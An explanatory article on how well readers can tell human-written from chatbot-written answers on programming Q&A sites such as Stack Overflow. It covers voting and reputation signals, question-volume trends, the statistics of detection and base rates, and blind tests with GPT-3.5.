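# Telling human-written answers from chatbot answers, and trust in online Q&amp;A

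## Q&amp;A sites, chatbot answers and three different judgements

A question-and-answer (Q&A) site is a public website where users post questions and other users answer them. The best known in programming is Stack Overflow, which Joel Spolsky and Jeff Atwood opened to the public in September 2008. For its first fourteen years, readers could assume that a person had written each answer. That assumption stopped being safe in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes fluent answers to almost any question. People began posting its output under their own names, and readers often have no direct way to see whether a person or a program wrote an answer. Researchers have since tested how well readers can tell the difference. Whether the advice is good is a separate question, and usually a more pressing one for someone with a broken program.

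### How a Q&A site sorts its answers

In *Stack Overflow Launches* (Joel on Software, 2008), Spolsky complained that a programmer using an ordinary discussion forum might have to read through seven pages of replies to find one useful post. His remedy was to add voting and editing. Each question should appear once and cover one narrow problem. Anyone may propose an answer, so a question can have several. Other users vote each answer up or down, and the site lists them by score rather than by date.

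A high score means that many more people clicked "up" than "down". That is some evidence of quality, but voters influence one another. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, distinguish two distortions. One is position bias: people read the answers at the top and so vote for them. The other is herding, where voters follow the count already on display. Their model gives the chance of an upvote as

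P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

where q is the answer's underlying quality, R the share of positive votes so far, L its relative length and D its rank on the page. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the Greek letters are weights that the researchers estimate from voting histories. With the weights in hand they can estimate how people would have voted had rank and earlier votes made no difference. The resulting order agreed with an outside assessment of quality better than the site's own order did. The outside assessor was itself a language model, GPT-4o, since nobody knows the true quality of millions of real answers.

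The person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted. The mark shows that the answer solved the asker's problem, or that the asker thought so. Stack Overflow's *OK, Now Define "Answered"* (2008) describes acceptance as a simple social convention and concedes that "not all question askers are equipped to recognize the best answer". Microsoft gives users of Microsoft Q&A much the same warning. Most sites in the Stack Exchange network put the accepted answer at the top whatever its score, but Stack Overflow is an exception, according to Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself. Acceptance also affects voting. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier work by Gantayat and colleagues, who found that once an asker had accepted an answer, voters favoured it over alternatives that had scored as well or better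 beforehand.

Users earn reputation points mainly when others vote for their posts, and Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) calls the total "a (very) rough measurement" of how far the community trusts someone. Points also unlock powers. Under the 2009 rules, a user with 15 points could flag a post, one with 2,000 could edit any question or answer, and one with 20,000 could vote to delete answers with negative scores. The total reflects an account's history, so someone who earned 20,000 points answering questions about databases may know little about encryption.

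Moderators, who rank above these users, are volunteers whom the community elects or the company appoints. When Stack Overflow published *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018), the network had more than 600 moderators, many of whom gave over ten hours a week. They follow up flags, remove spam, settle disputes and suspend users. They are not responsible for checking that each answer is technically correct, so the fact that an answer remains on the page is weak evidence that it works.

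All these signals can be weak, most clearly in computer security. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, collected answers from 2008 to 2017 containing Java code that used security libraries. They picked out code that recurred in near-identical copies and labelled it by hand, which left 785 secure posts and 644 insecure ones. The insecure posts had a higher average score, 14 against 5, and about twice the views. Of the 536 accepted answers they examined, 239 (45%) were insecure, as were 26 of the 72 posts by users with at least 20,000 points. Security is a hard case because insecure code often runs well, so a voter who tries it sees nothing wrong. The researchers also judged old answers by later standards, so the 45% should not be applied to programming answers in general. Still, people wrote all these insecure answers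 years before ChatGPT.

Votes, acceptance, reputation and moderation don't certify who wrote a text either. Users vote on and accept answers in response to the text, and moderators see the same text as everyone else. Reputation is attached to an account, and the name beside an answer shows only which account posted it. From the start, that account's owner was not necessarily the sole author of a Stack Overflow answer. Spolsky invited users to correct and expand one another's answers, and he recommended merging several incomplete answers into one long one as an easy way to earn reputation.

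### How chatbot text reaches a site

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what a user types. It runs on a language model, a statistical system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and then tune using people's ratings of its replies. A chatbot can write about Linux in the same even tone whether or not what it writes is true.

The simplest way to post a chatbot answer on a Q&A site is to copy and paste it. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software for detecting such posts, describes people submitting ChatGPT's answers in bulk without the expertise to check them, which overloaded Stack Overflow's volunteers and led the site to ban the practice. Other people reword the output first, cutting the introduction or swapping in their own variable names. Someone who knows the solution but writes English with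 difficulty may instead draft an answer and ask a chatbot to tidy the prose. Both the reworded output and the tidied draft are mixed answers that can't be cleanly attributed to either a person or a chatbot. The tidied draft expresses a person's knowledge in a chatbot's sentences, so a reader who goes by style could easily take it for a chatbot answer.

A model can do the rewording itself. To build varied test material, Ma and colleagues had a model imitate a human tone, add filler words and leave out words that tend to give chatbots away.

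Finally, the site may offer generated text itself. *Introducing the Heap, the software engineering blog for everyone*, a page on Stack Overflow's blog, lists AI Assist, stackoverflow.ai and Stack Overflow for Agents. The first two use the site's human answers to write new replies, and the third is an exchange for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Someone who opens one of these tools at least knows that software is writing the reply, but nothing marks a chatbot answer pasted into an ordinary thread.

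### Three judgements about one answer

Suppose a user asks how to find out which program on a Linux computer has a certain file open. A reply appears within a minute:

> You can run the built-in command `openby report.txt` to list every program using the file, then add `--release` to close it safely without losing data.

The reply is clear, polite and specific, but Linux has no `openby` command. The example is invented, but Ma and colleagues give a very similar one, in which ChatGPT recommends a nonexistent command, `git delete commit`, to undo a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of code.

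A reader of the `openby` answer has three judgements to make. The source judgement is whether a person or a chatbot wrote the answer, and the correctness judgement is whether it is right. The reliance judgement is whether to act on it, for example by running the command or putting it in a script. Reliance should depend on the stakes as well as the answer. Typing `openby` on a spare machine is harmless and immediately shows that the answer is wrong, because the computer cannot find the command.

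A reader can get one of these judgements right and still get the others wrong. Suppose a chatbot wrote the answer and three people read it. The first recognises that a chatbot wrote it, believes that chatbots are dependable on Linux, and adds the command to a script that runs overnight on a company server. She is right about the source but wrong to believe the answer and to rely on it. The second looks in the manual, finds no `openby`, and correctly concludes that the answer is wrong. But he assumes that a person wrote it and was misremembering some add-on, so he downloads a program of that name from an unfamiliar site and runs it. The third thinks that a person wrote the answer and that it is correct, but she doesn't run the command because it is untested and the machine belongs to a customer. Her decision not to rely on the answer is sound, even though she is wrong about both its source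 and its correctness.

A reader may also correctly identify a good answer as a chatbot's, reject it for that reason alone, and waste time looking for a solution it already gave. Source can still be useful evidence about correctness if chatbots and people make different kinds of mistakes or make them at different rates, but it can't replace checking the answer itself.

Many developers seem to think about reliance in these terms. Stack Overflow (2026) asked participants in its annual survey how far they trust AI tools' output at work, and 48% of the 14,304 who replied chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16% limited their trust to low-risk tasks. Respondents were describing their own habits with tools they had knowingly chosen to use, so the figures do not show what the same developers do with an answer of unknown origin.

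### Two ways of testing the source judgement

Researchers mostly measure source judgement with one of two formats. In a paired test, the reader sees one human-written answer and one chatbot answer and must say which is which. In a single-answer test, the reader sees one answer and must say whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The chance level is the score that guessing would give. It is 50% in a paired test, and also in a single-answer test if both sources are equally common. If 90 of 100 answers are human-written, a reader who says "a person" every time scores 90% without any skill.

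A paired test is also easier, and signal detection theory, a standard model of perception, can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose a reader's impressions of how machine-like answers are follow a bell curve for each kind of answer, with the average d standard deviations higher for chatbot answers. Judging a single answer with the best possible cut-off, the reader is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Given one answer of each kind, the reader picks the more machine-like one and is right with probability Φ(d/√2). A reader who scores 80% on pairs would therefore score about 72% on single answers with the same sensitivity. The model assumes that impressions of the two kinds of answer are equally spread out and independent, which may not be true in practice, so the 72% is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

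Someone reading a Q&A site in the ordinary way has less information than in either format. A question may have several answers, but nobody has told the reader that exactly one came from a chatbot, or how common chatbot answers are.

### Fewer new questions, and an archive still in use

Stack Overflow now receives very few new questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports these counts from a query of the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database:

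| Month | New questions, excluding deleted ones |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Users and moderators have had longer to delete questions from the older months, so the real fall is probably steeper. The counts also vary a little with the date of the query. For July 2026, an earlier report gave 1,442 questions, KIberblick's later query returned 1,175, and the blog post *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* gives 1,346, citing the Stack Exchange API. Figures for the peak differ more, and ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) puts it at more than 250,000 a month. With either peak figure, the September 2026 count is less than 0.5% of the peak.

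The company replied on 29 October 2026. In the long extract in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it argues that people now reach the same knowledge by other routes, including AI assistants trained on the site's answers. It gives no count of its own there and doesn't dispute anyone else's.

Chatbots only partly explain the fall. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and the monthly count had nearly halved by the time ChatGPT appeared. Developers who spoke to ITPro blamed unfriendly moderation as well as AI. The much faster drop since then fits with people taking their questions to chatbots. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents said they ask an AI agent for answers, and 64% said they visit the site less often for simple questions.

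The counts show where people ask questions, but they are not evidence that readers cannot tell chatbot answers from human-written ones. A developer who types a question into ChatGPT knows that a chatbot will write the reply, so they don't have to judge its source. People may prefer a chatbot because it is quick, or because it never closes a question as a duplicate.

The source of an answer on the site still matters because people still read the archive, which Liu and colleagues put at over 24 million questions and 36 million answers. In the 2026 survey, 16% of respondents said they visited more often to check the sources of AI answers. An unrecognised chatbot answer is a particular problem for these visitors, who want independent confirmation but may be comparing one chatbot's output with another's. An old date is some evidence that a person wrote an answer. When Ma and colleagues needed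 answers that people had certainly written, they took only posts created by November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. But users can edit old answers, and a search by creation date will return the edited text.

Meanwhile, programmers' discussions have moved to other public sites. One developer told ITPro that programmers now discuss problems with a particular piece of software on GitHub Issues, the pages where its developers track faults. Microsoft Q&A has votes, accepted answers and reputation points much like Stack Overflow's. People can paste, reword or polish chatbot text on any of these sites, and readers there face the same three judgements as on Stack Overflow.

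## Why the two kinds of answer can look alike, and what that does to accuracy

Chatbot answers resemble human-written ones partly because developers train language models on people's writing, and partly because people now write with chatbots. But some of what developers do to make chatbot answers pleasant to read also makes them easier to recognise.

### How models come to write like people

A model that learns to predict the next word picks up the patterns of its training text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT's training text as broad public corpora, and Stack Overflow points to AI assistants trained on its answers. Many of those answers consist of a sentence of diagnosis, a block of code and a warning about older versions, so a chatbot will tend to answer programming questions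 in the same format. Developers keep much of the later tuning private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of an answer's style comes from forums.

Newer models' answers seem to be closer to people's. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) compared correct answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short social stories. A statistical analysis of twelve features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, identified the source with 98.3% accuracy for pairs of human and GPT-4 answers, and 92.5% for pairs of human and GPT-5 answers. Human readers asked to pick out the chatbot's answer were right roughly 75% of the time with GPT-4 and 65% with GPT-5 (converted from the researchers' sensitivity scores). So GPT-5's text still contained most of the evidence about its source, but readers missed a lot of it. These answers were about irony and deception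 in stories, and programming answers may differ.

Developers also tune models on people's ratings, which rewards polite, complete and well-organised replies. A good human answerer presumably aims for the same qualities. But the tuning also seems to leave marks, such as overuse of "delve" and "meticulous". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that neither the models' architecture nor their training text explains this overuse, but that the pattern is consistent with an origin in human ratings. It adds that a follow-up study of a Llama model linked the overuse to ratings more directly. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), attributes more to training text, saying that journalists and academics use many em dashes and that models exaggerate the habit. Both accounts could be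 right, since the word and punctuation habits may have different origins. The marks also change. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 favoured "delve" much less than earlier models did.

Technical subjects leave less room for personal style. The Linux question about which program has a file open has a standard answer, `lsof report.txt`, and both a chatbot and anyone who knows the command will write more or less that line. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detecting AI text, Schnell (2026) notes that technical disciplines may encourage standard wording, but treats how much overlap this causes as an empirical question. The argument works best for a one-line command. The writer of a long answer has to decide what to explain, in what order and what to leave out, and people and chatbots may well decide differently.

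### How people come to write like models

Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a draft ends up with mixed text, and in some fields mixed text is now the norm. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.19 million papers using 379 words that had become more common since ChatGPT's release. For each word they extrapolated the trend from 2018–2022 to estimate how often it would have appeared without chatbots. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against an expected 33%. If every chatbot-edited abstract contained the word, the share of edited abstracts would be

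(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

and if only some of them did, the share must be higher. Using many words at once gives a tighter estimate, and for full papers it reached 89%. That counts every paper with signs of chatbot help in any part, however small.

Biomedical authors often write in a second language and have strong reasons to polish their prose. The estimates for 2025 ran from 28% for papers with first authors in the UK to 85% for South Korea. Bestvater and colleagues ran a detector over a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from the open web in July 2026. They found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of the pages, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The detector had also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the flagged pages are false alarms. None of these figures is an estimate for Q&A sites.

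Polishing by language models makes different people's prose more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, depending on the texts and the model. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared models' revisions of 86 student essays from 2021 with the students' own. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models moved all the essays the same way, even when told to make minimal edits, and into a region of the researchers' map of meaning that no human-written essay had occupied.

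A human draft tidied by a chatbot comes to look like a chatbot answer, and both look less like what people write unaided. A reader may therefore still recognise unaided human writing but have little chance of telling a tidied draft from a fully generated answer.

The two studies differ on whether a text keeps its meaning after polishing. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of their similarity scores between original and polished texts were above 0.95. But in one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and a model that was supposed to fix only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. An automatic similarity score can stay high despite such a reversal. In a technical answer, a reversal like this could turn a safe instruction into a harmful one.

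People may also pick up chatbot phrasing and use it without a chatbot open. Unscripted speech can show this, because nobody can paste text into a conversation. Yakura and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted speech from podcasts. They compared the use of each word ChatGPT favours with a baseline built from other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its baseline between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a margin the researchers consider credible. In an experiment by the same team, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58%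 of the time and the alternative 23%.

It is unclear how much this matters for written answers. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found only a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, and does not firmly attribute it to chatbots, since some of the words may already have been becoming more common. "Delve" later fell to 15% below its comparison in the science and technology podcasts, as the public learned to associate it with ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues mention that people also avoid such words in writing, and say it is unclear whether copying or avoiding is stronger. They expect both to have smaller and slower effects than direct editing, which seems right. A few borrowed words won't make a person's whole answer read like a chatbot's, but they could mislead a reader who treats a single word as proof.

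### What careful prose used to show

Before ChatGPT, a long, clear and well-organised answer took time to write. Someone who knew the subject could write one fairly quickly, but someone who didn't would have to research it first and would often give up. Careful prose was therefore a hint that its author knew the subject. Economists call this a costly signal, following a model that Michael Spence published in 1973. Such a signal is informative when able people can produce it more easily than others. Once anyone can get careful prose from a chatbot without effort, it no longer helps readers tell who knows the subject.

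Galdin and Silbert tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) with data from Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for small jobs with a short written proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job description. Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored had the same advantage as a bid about $26 lower. In the 2024 data, that advantage was worth about $15. In the earlier period, a given worker's proposals were also more tailored when she spent longer on them, but among proposals from the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

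The researchers then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from written proposals. In that market, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, because proposals still had some value to employers in 2024.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the AI tool's launch in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which. Employers relied more on past performance instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Both studies use data from the same platform, so they are not fully independent.

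The mechanism applies to Q&A sites better than the numbers do. Galdin and Silbert found that employers valued tailoring, but found no clear value for a second group of criteria that included good English and a professional tone. If readers of answers are similar, polish alone was never much of a signal. The closest equivalent to tailoring is an answer that addresses the asker's own code, error message and software version, and a chatbot does that too if someone pastes in the whole question.

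An answer also differs from a proposal because it is the work itself rather than a promise of future work, so readers can often test it. The loss matters most to readers who can't. Reputation is a weaker fallback for them than it is in freelancing, where people earn it by completing paid jobs. Stack Overflow users earn it mainly from votes on their posts, and chatbot answers can get votes too.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the complexity of prose in scientific preprints by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether each preprint later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in preprints without signs of chatbot help, but with a worse chance in those with such signs. The researchers say they have not shown cause and effect,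 and their detector almost certainly misses chatbot text that authors edited heavily. Long sentences hardly improve a Linux answer, so the exact reversal may not occur on Q&A sites. It is more plausible that polish has become a less reliable sign of quality there too.

### The best possible score on a single text

If the two kinds of answer overlap, there is a ceiling on how well anyone can separate them. Schnell derives it from a standard result in decision theory. Let H(x) be the probability that a human answerer produces the text x, and C(x) the probability that a chatbot does. Suppose that both sources are equally common and that a judge knows all these probabilities. The best rule is to name whichever source is more likely to produce the text in front of her. She is then wrong whenever the less likely source wrote it, so her error rate is

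error = ½ Σ min(H(x), C(x))

where Σ means adding up over all possible texts. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are:

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − C(x)| = 1 − Σ min(H(x), C(x))

The second equality holds because the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them, and each set of probabilities adds up to one. Putting the two lines together gives

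best accuracy = 1 − error = (1 + TV)/2

As an invented example, suppose that a judge sees only which of three forms an answer takes:

| Form of answer | Human-written | Chatbot | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Command and short explanation | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Numbered steps and summary | 20% | 50% | 20% |

The last column adds up to 70%, so TV is 0.3 and the best possible accuracy is 65%. With a TV of 0, the judge can only guess. To be right every time, she needs a TV of 1, which would mean no text could come from both sources. But either a person or a chatbot could write an answer consisting only of `lsof report.txt`.

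Reading the explanation as well as the form, or reading a longer answer, can raise the ceiling on a judge's accuracy but never lower it. The formula doesn't guarantee that real readers will get near that ceiling, and the people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment clearly didn't. The TV between human and chatbot text also varies. Schnell points out that people write differently depending on their subject, education and native language, while a chatbot's output depends on the model, the prompt and later editing. A score from one site and one model is therefore a poor guide to other sites or models.

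### From pairs to single answers

Nobody can calculate TV for real answers, because nobody knows the probability of every possible text. We can get around this by using test scores with the bell-curve model from the previous section, where d is the gap between readers' average impressions of the two kinds of answer.

The two accuracy formulas follow from that gap. For a single answer, the best cut-off is halfway between the averages, d/2 from each, so the accuracy is Φ(d/2). In a pair, the difference between the two impressions averages d. Variances add when impressions are independent, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, and the accuracy is Φ(d/√2).

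In one small 2023 test, programmers correctly identified the chatbot's answer in a pair 80.75% of the time. Since Φ(0.869) is about 0.8075, d is 0.869 × √2, or about 1.23. The same readers should then score Φ(0.614), or about 73%, on single answers. By the formula for the best accuracy, that corresponds to a total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 between the two sets of impressions. The texts themselves may be further apart, since readers overlook some of the evidence.

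Readers' impressions of the two answers in a pair are probably not independent, because both answers address the same question. A question that invites a list of steps, for example, may make both look more machine-like. Comparing the answers cancels out that effect, but judging one answer alone does not. If half of the variance in impressions comes from the question, the same 80.75% accuracy on pairs implies only about 67% on single answers. The figure would also change if readers differed widely in ability.

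### When most answers are human-written

How often an accusation of chatbot use is right depends on both the judge's accuracy and the base rate, which is the share of chatbot answers among all the answers being judged. If a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 answers, a judge who is 73% accurate on both kinds correctly identifies 73 of the chatbot answers. She also mistakes 27% of the 900 human-written answers for chatbot answers, which adds 243 false accusations. About 23% of her 316 accusations are therefore right.

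If half the answers came from chatbots, 73% of the same judge's accusations would be right. If a third did, about 58% would be. In a starker example from Schnell, a detector is 95% accurate on both human-written and AI-generated essays, but only 1% of the essays are AI-generated, so about 16% of its accusations are right.

A judge who knows that chatbot answers are rare should demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone. If d is 1.23 and 100 of 1,000 answers come from chatbots, the cut-off that gives the most correct verdicts is far stricter than the halfway point. With that cut-off, she catches only about 12 of the 100 chatbot answers and wrongly flags about 7 of the 900 human ones. She is right on about 905 answers, compared with 900 if she never accused anyone.

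### Judging an account by several answers

More evidence helps more than a stricter cut-off does. Suppose the judge reads five answers from each of 1,000 accounts, 100 of which post only chatbot answers, and averages her impressions. If the five impressions are independent, averaging shrinks the random variation by a factor of √5 and leaves the gap between the two kinds unchanged, so the effective separation becomes 1.23 × √5, or about 2.75. Accuracy rises to about 92%. She now catches 92 accounts and falsely accuses 76, so about 55% of her accusations are right. Taking the majority of five yes-or-no verdicts gives only about 87% accuracy, because it leaves out how strong each impression was.

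Assuming independence is optimistic, because someone who writes formal, tidy English does so in every post, and all five answers will look machine-like. If impressions of answers from the same account have a correlation of 0.5, the effective separation is only about 1.59 and accuracy drops to 79%.

| Judgement, with 10% from chatbots | Chatbot cases caught, out of 100 | People falsely accused, out of 900 | Accusations that are right |
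|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, halfway cut-off | 73 | 243 | 23% |
| One answer, strict cut-off | 12 | 7 | 62% |
| Five independent answers | 92 | 76 | 55% |
| Five answers, correlation 0.5 | 79 | 193 | 29% |

The percentages come from unrounded counts.

Mixed answers distort these calculations more, because every formula so far assumes that each answer comes entirely from a person or entirely from a chatbot. Suppose that 200 of the 900 people in the single-answer example knew the solution but had a chatbot tidy their English, and that their answers now look exactly like chatbot answers. The judge flags 146 of them, along with 73 chatbot answers and 189 answers by people who wrote unaided. If a tidied answer counts as a person's work, about 18% of the 408 flagged answers are correctly flagged. If any use of a chatbot counts, about 54% are. Only the definition differs, so a site has to define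 "chatbot answer" before anyone can say how accurate its readers are.

A single account can also contain both kinds of answer. If someone writes three answers herself and pastes in two from a chatbot, averaging over all five obscures the evidence about each one.

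## Blind tests with programming answers and code

In three studies from 2023 and 2024, researchers asked programmers whether a person or ChatGPT had written an answer or a piece of code. In two of the studies, participants saw pairs of answers to Stack Overflow questions and picked out the chatbot's answer more than 80% of the time. In the third, participants saw single pieces of code and did no better than guessing. All three studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. Far stronger models have since replaced it, so these results don't show how well readers would do today, but the reasons the scores differ are still relevant.

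### Picking the chatbot's answer from a pair

In *Who Answers It Better?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 517 Stack Overflow questions, checked its answers by hand, and judged 52% of them wrong. They then used eight of the questions in a test with people, five that ChatGPT had answered wrongly and three correctly. The questions were about JavaScript, HTML/CSS, C++, PHP and Python.

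The team recruited twelve participants by word of mouth, eleven of them students and one a software engineer. Eight described themselves as proficient programmers, and four had never used ChatGPT. For each question they read ChatGPT's answer and the accepted answer from Stack Overflow, in random order and with the same fonts and code formatting, and rated both for correctness and other qualities. They then said which answer they preferred, which one they thought a machine had written, and which one, if either, was wrong. They could search the web and read documentation, but not open Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes and completed about five questions, which produced 56 rated pairs in total.

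Participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 80.75% of the time, clearly above the 50% expected by chance. The figure is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Kabir and colleagues give no counts, but if 45 of the 56 guesses were right (80.4%), a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 89%. The real uncertainty is larger because the guesses came from only twelve people and eight questions. No whole number out of 56 comes to exactly 80.75%, and the reported failure rate of 14.25% leaves 5% unexplained. The percentages may be averages of the participants' individual scores.

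A few of the accepted answers counted as human-written could also have come from a chatbot, despite Stack Overflow's ban, because 251 of the 517 questions dated from after ChatGPT's release.

In *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023), Bowen Xu, Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test and reported 86%. They sampled 20 Java and 20 Python questions from 2022, all with more than five upvotes, and paired each accepted answer with one from GPT-3.5. Seven programmers took part, two per question. The programmers rated both answers and looked for factual errors before guessing which one came from AI. They could also choose "I cannot recognize".

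They skipped questions they had already read or didn't know enough to judge, which left 14 questionnaires (17%) unanswered. That percentage implies about 80 questionnaires, or two for each question, but the researchers give the total as 40.

### Recognising the wrong answer

Kabir's participants were less successful at judging correctness. They identified the wrong answer 60.66% of the time, while random guessing among the three options (the first answer, the second or neither) would have scored about 33%. But a participant who called an answer wrong whenever she recognised it as ChatGPT's would have caught about 81% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, assuming that she recognised those as often as the correct ones. Participants evidently didn't assume that an answer was wrong whenever they thought ChatGPT had written it. That was reasonable, since they couldn't have known that ChatGPT had got five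 of the eight questions wrong.

In interviews afterwards, ten of the twelve participants said they had looked for flaws in the reasoning, seven had looked up unfamiliar terms or concepts, and four had compared the two answers to see which made more sense. When they had missed an error, seven blamed ChatGPT's logical and comprehensive explanations and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but a test this small could easily fail to find one. They observed that participants caught only obvious errors, and often missed those that could be found only by running the code or reading the documentation. Participants had an average of just over four minutes for each pair, including all the ratings, which left little time for such checks.

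*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different task. In this experiment, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are checkable statements about what a piece of code should do. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

Kabir's participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 34.82% of cases, and 77.27% of the answers they preferred in those cases were wrong. But five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the test were wrong, so if participants had chosen at random, about 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they picked would be expected to be wrong. A figure of 77.27% fits 17 wrong answers out of 22, and random choice would produce at least that many about one time in nine. All participants also saw the questions in the same order and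 few can have finished, so the share of wrong answers among the ChatGPT answers they read may have been higher or lower than 62.5%. The result is good evidence that people sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a correct one, but weak evidence that wrong answers have any special appeal.

An early preprint of the same paper has caused some confusion about how often participants preferred ChatGPT's answer. Its abstract gives the figure as 39.34%. In the final version, the figure is 34.82%, and 39.34% is the share of wrong answers that participants overlooked.

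In the other paired study, participants reported factual errors in 27% of ChatGPT's answers and 2% of the human-written ones. They thought that 52% of ChatGPT's answers fully addressed the question, compared with 84% of the human-written answers. The 27% includes only factual errors that participants noticed, and Kabir and colleagues' results suggest that readers miss many. It is not directly comparable with Kabir and colleagues' 52% error rate, which also includes faulty code and answers that misunderstood the question.

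### Can users "easily distinguish" the two?

Bowen Xu and colleagues conclude from their 86% result that "human users can easily distinguish human-written and ChatGPT-generated answers". They add that this reduces the risk of using ChatGPT for software questions. The test does not fully support either claim.

It is unclear what the 86% measures. The researchers say that participants could tell the answers apart for 86% of questions, but most questions had two readers. To reach 86%, each of two independent readers would need to be right 63% of the time if a question counted as a success when at least one was right, or about 93% of the time if both had to be right. The researchers may have meant 86% of responses, which would put their result close to Kabir's.

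Even on that reading, participants had a lot of help, because they knew that exactly one of the two answers came from AI and had just examined both closely. By the conversion in the previous section, 86% on pairs corresponds to only about 78% on single answers.

The choice of questions also helped participants tell the answers apart. The questions all dated from 2022, while GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so some of its answers were out of date. One participant preferred a human-written answer because it used "the latest knowledge". A chatbot that can search the web could avoid this problem. Because the researchers used only accepted answers to well-liked questions, participants were comparing GPT-3.5 with some of the site's better human writing. A hurried or mistaken human answer might have been harder to tell from GPT-3.5's.

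A more basic problem with the claim about risk is that recognising a chatbot answer doesn't by itself protect a reader from bad advice. Kabir's participants recognised about four in five chatbot answers but missed the errors in about two in five of the wrong ones.

The 86% figure supports the narrower conclusion that, in 2023, programmers could usually tell which of two answers came from GPT-3.5 if they knew that one did and read both carefully.

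### Functions without explanations

In the third study, *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), Xiaodan Xu, Ni and colleagues mainly aimed to build a detector for code, but they first wanted to know how well developers could tell generated code from human-written code without one. They collected functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) from public GitHub projects, along with the descriptions programmers had written for them. In April 2023 they gave these descriptions to GPT-3.5 and asked it to act as a software developer and reply with code and no explanation.

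For the test, the team randomly chose 10 Python functions written by humans and 10 by ChatGPT, and the same numbers in Java. They deleted all comments, the plain-language notes programmers leave in code, because these might have influenced the verdicts. Developers with three to five years' experience then judged the functions one at a time in an online survey. The team received 21 valid responses for Python and 23 for Java.

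Accuracy was 50% for Python and 49.75% for Java. Participants judged ChatGPT's functions to be human-written 58.86% of the time and human functions to be ChatGPT's 41.59% of the time, which matches 259 and 183 judgements out of 440 for each type. They answered "ChatGPT" about 41% of the time whether or not ChatGPT had written the function, so they leaned towards "human" and showed no ability to tell the two apart.

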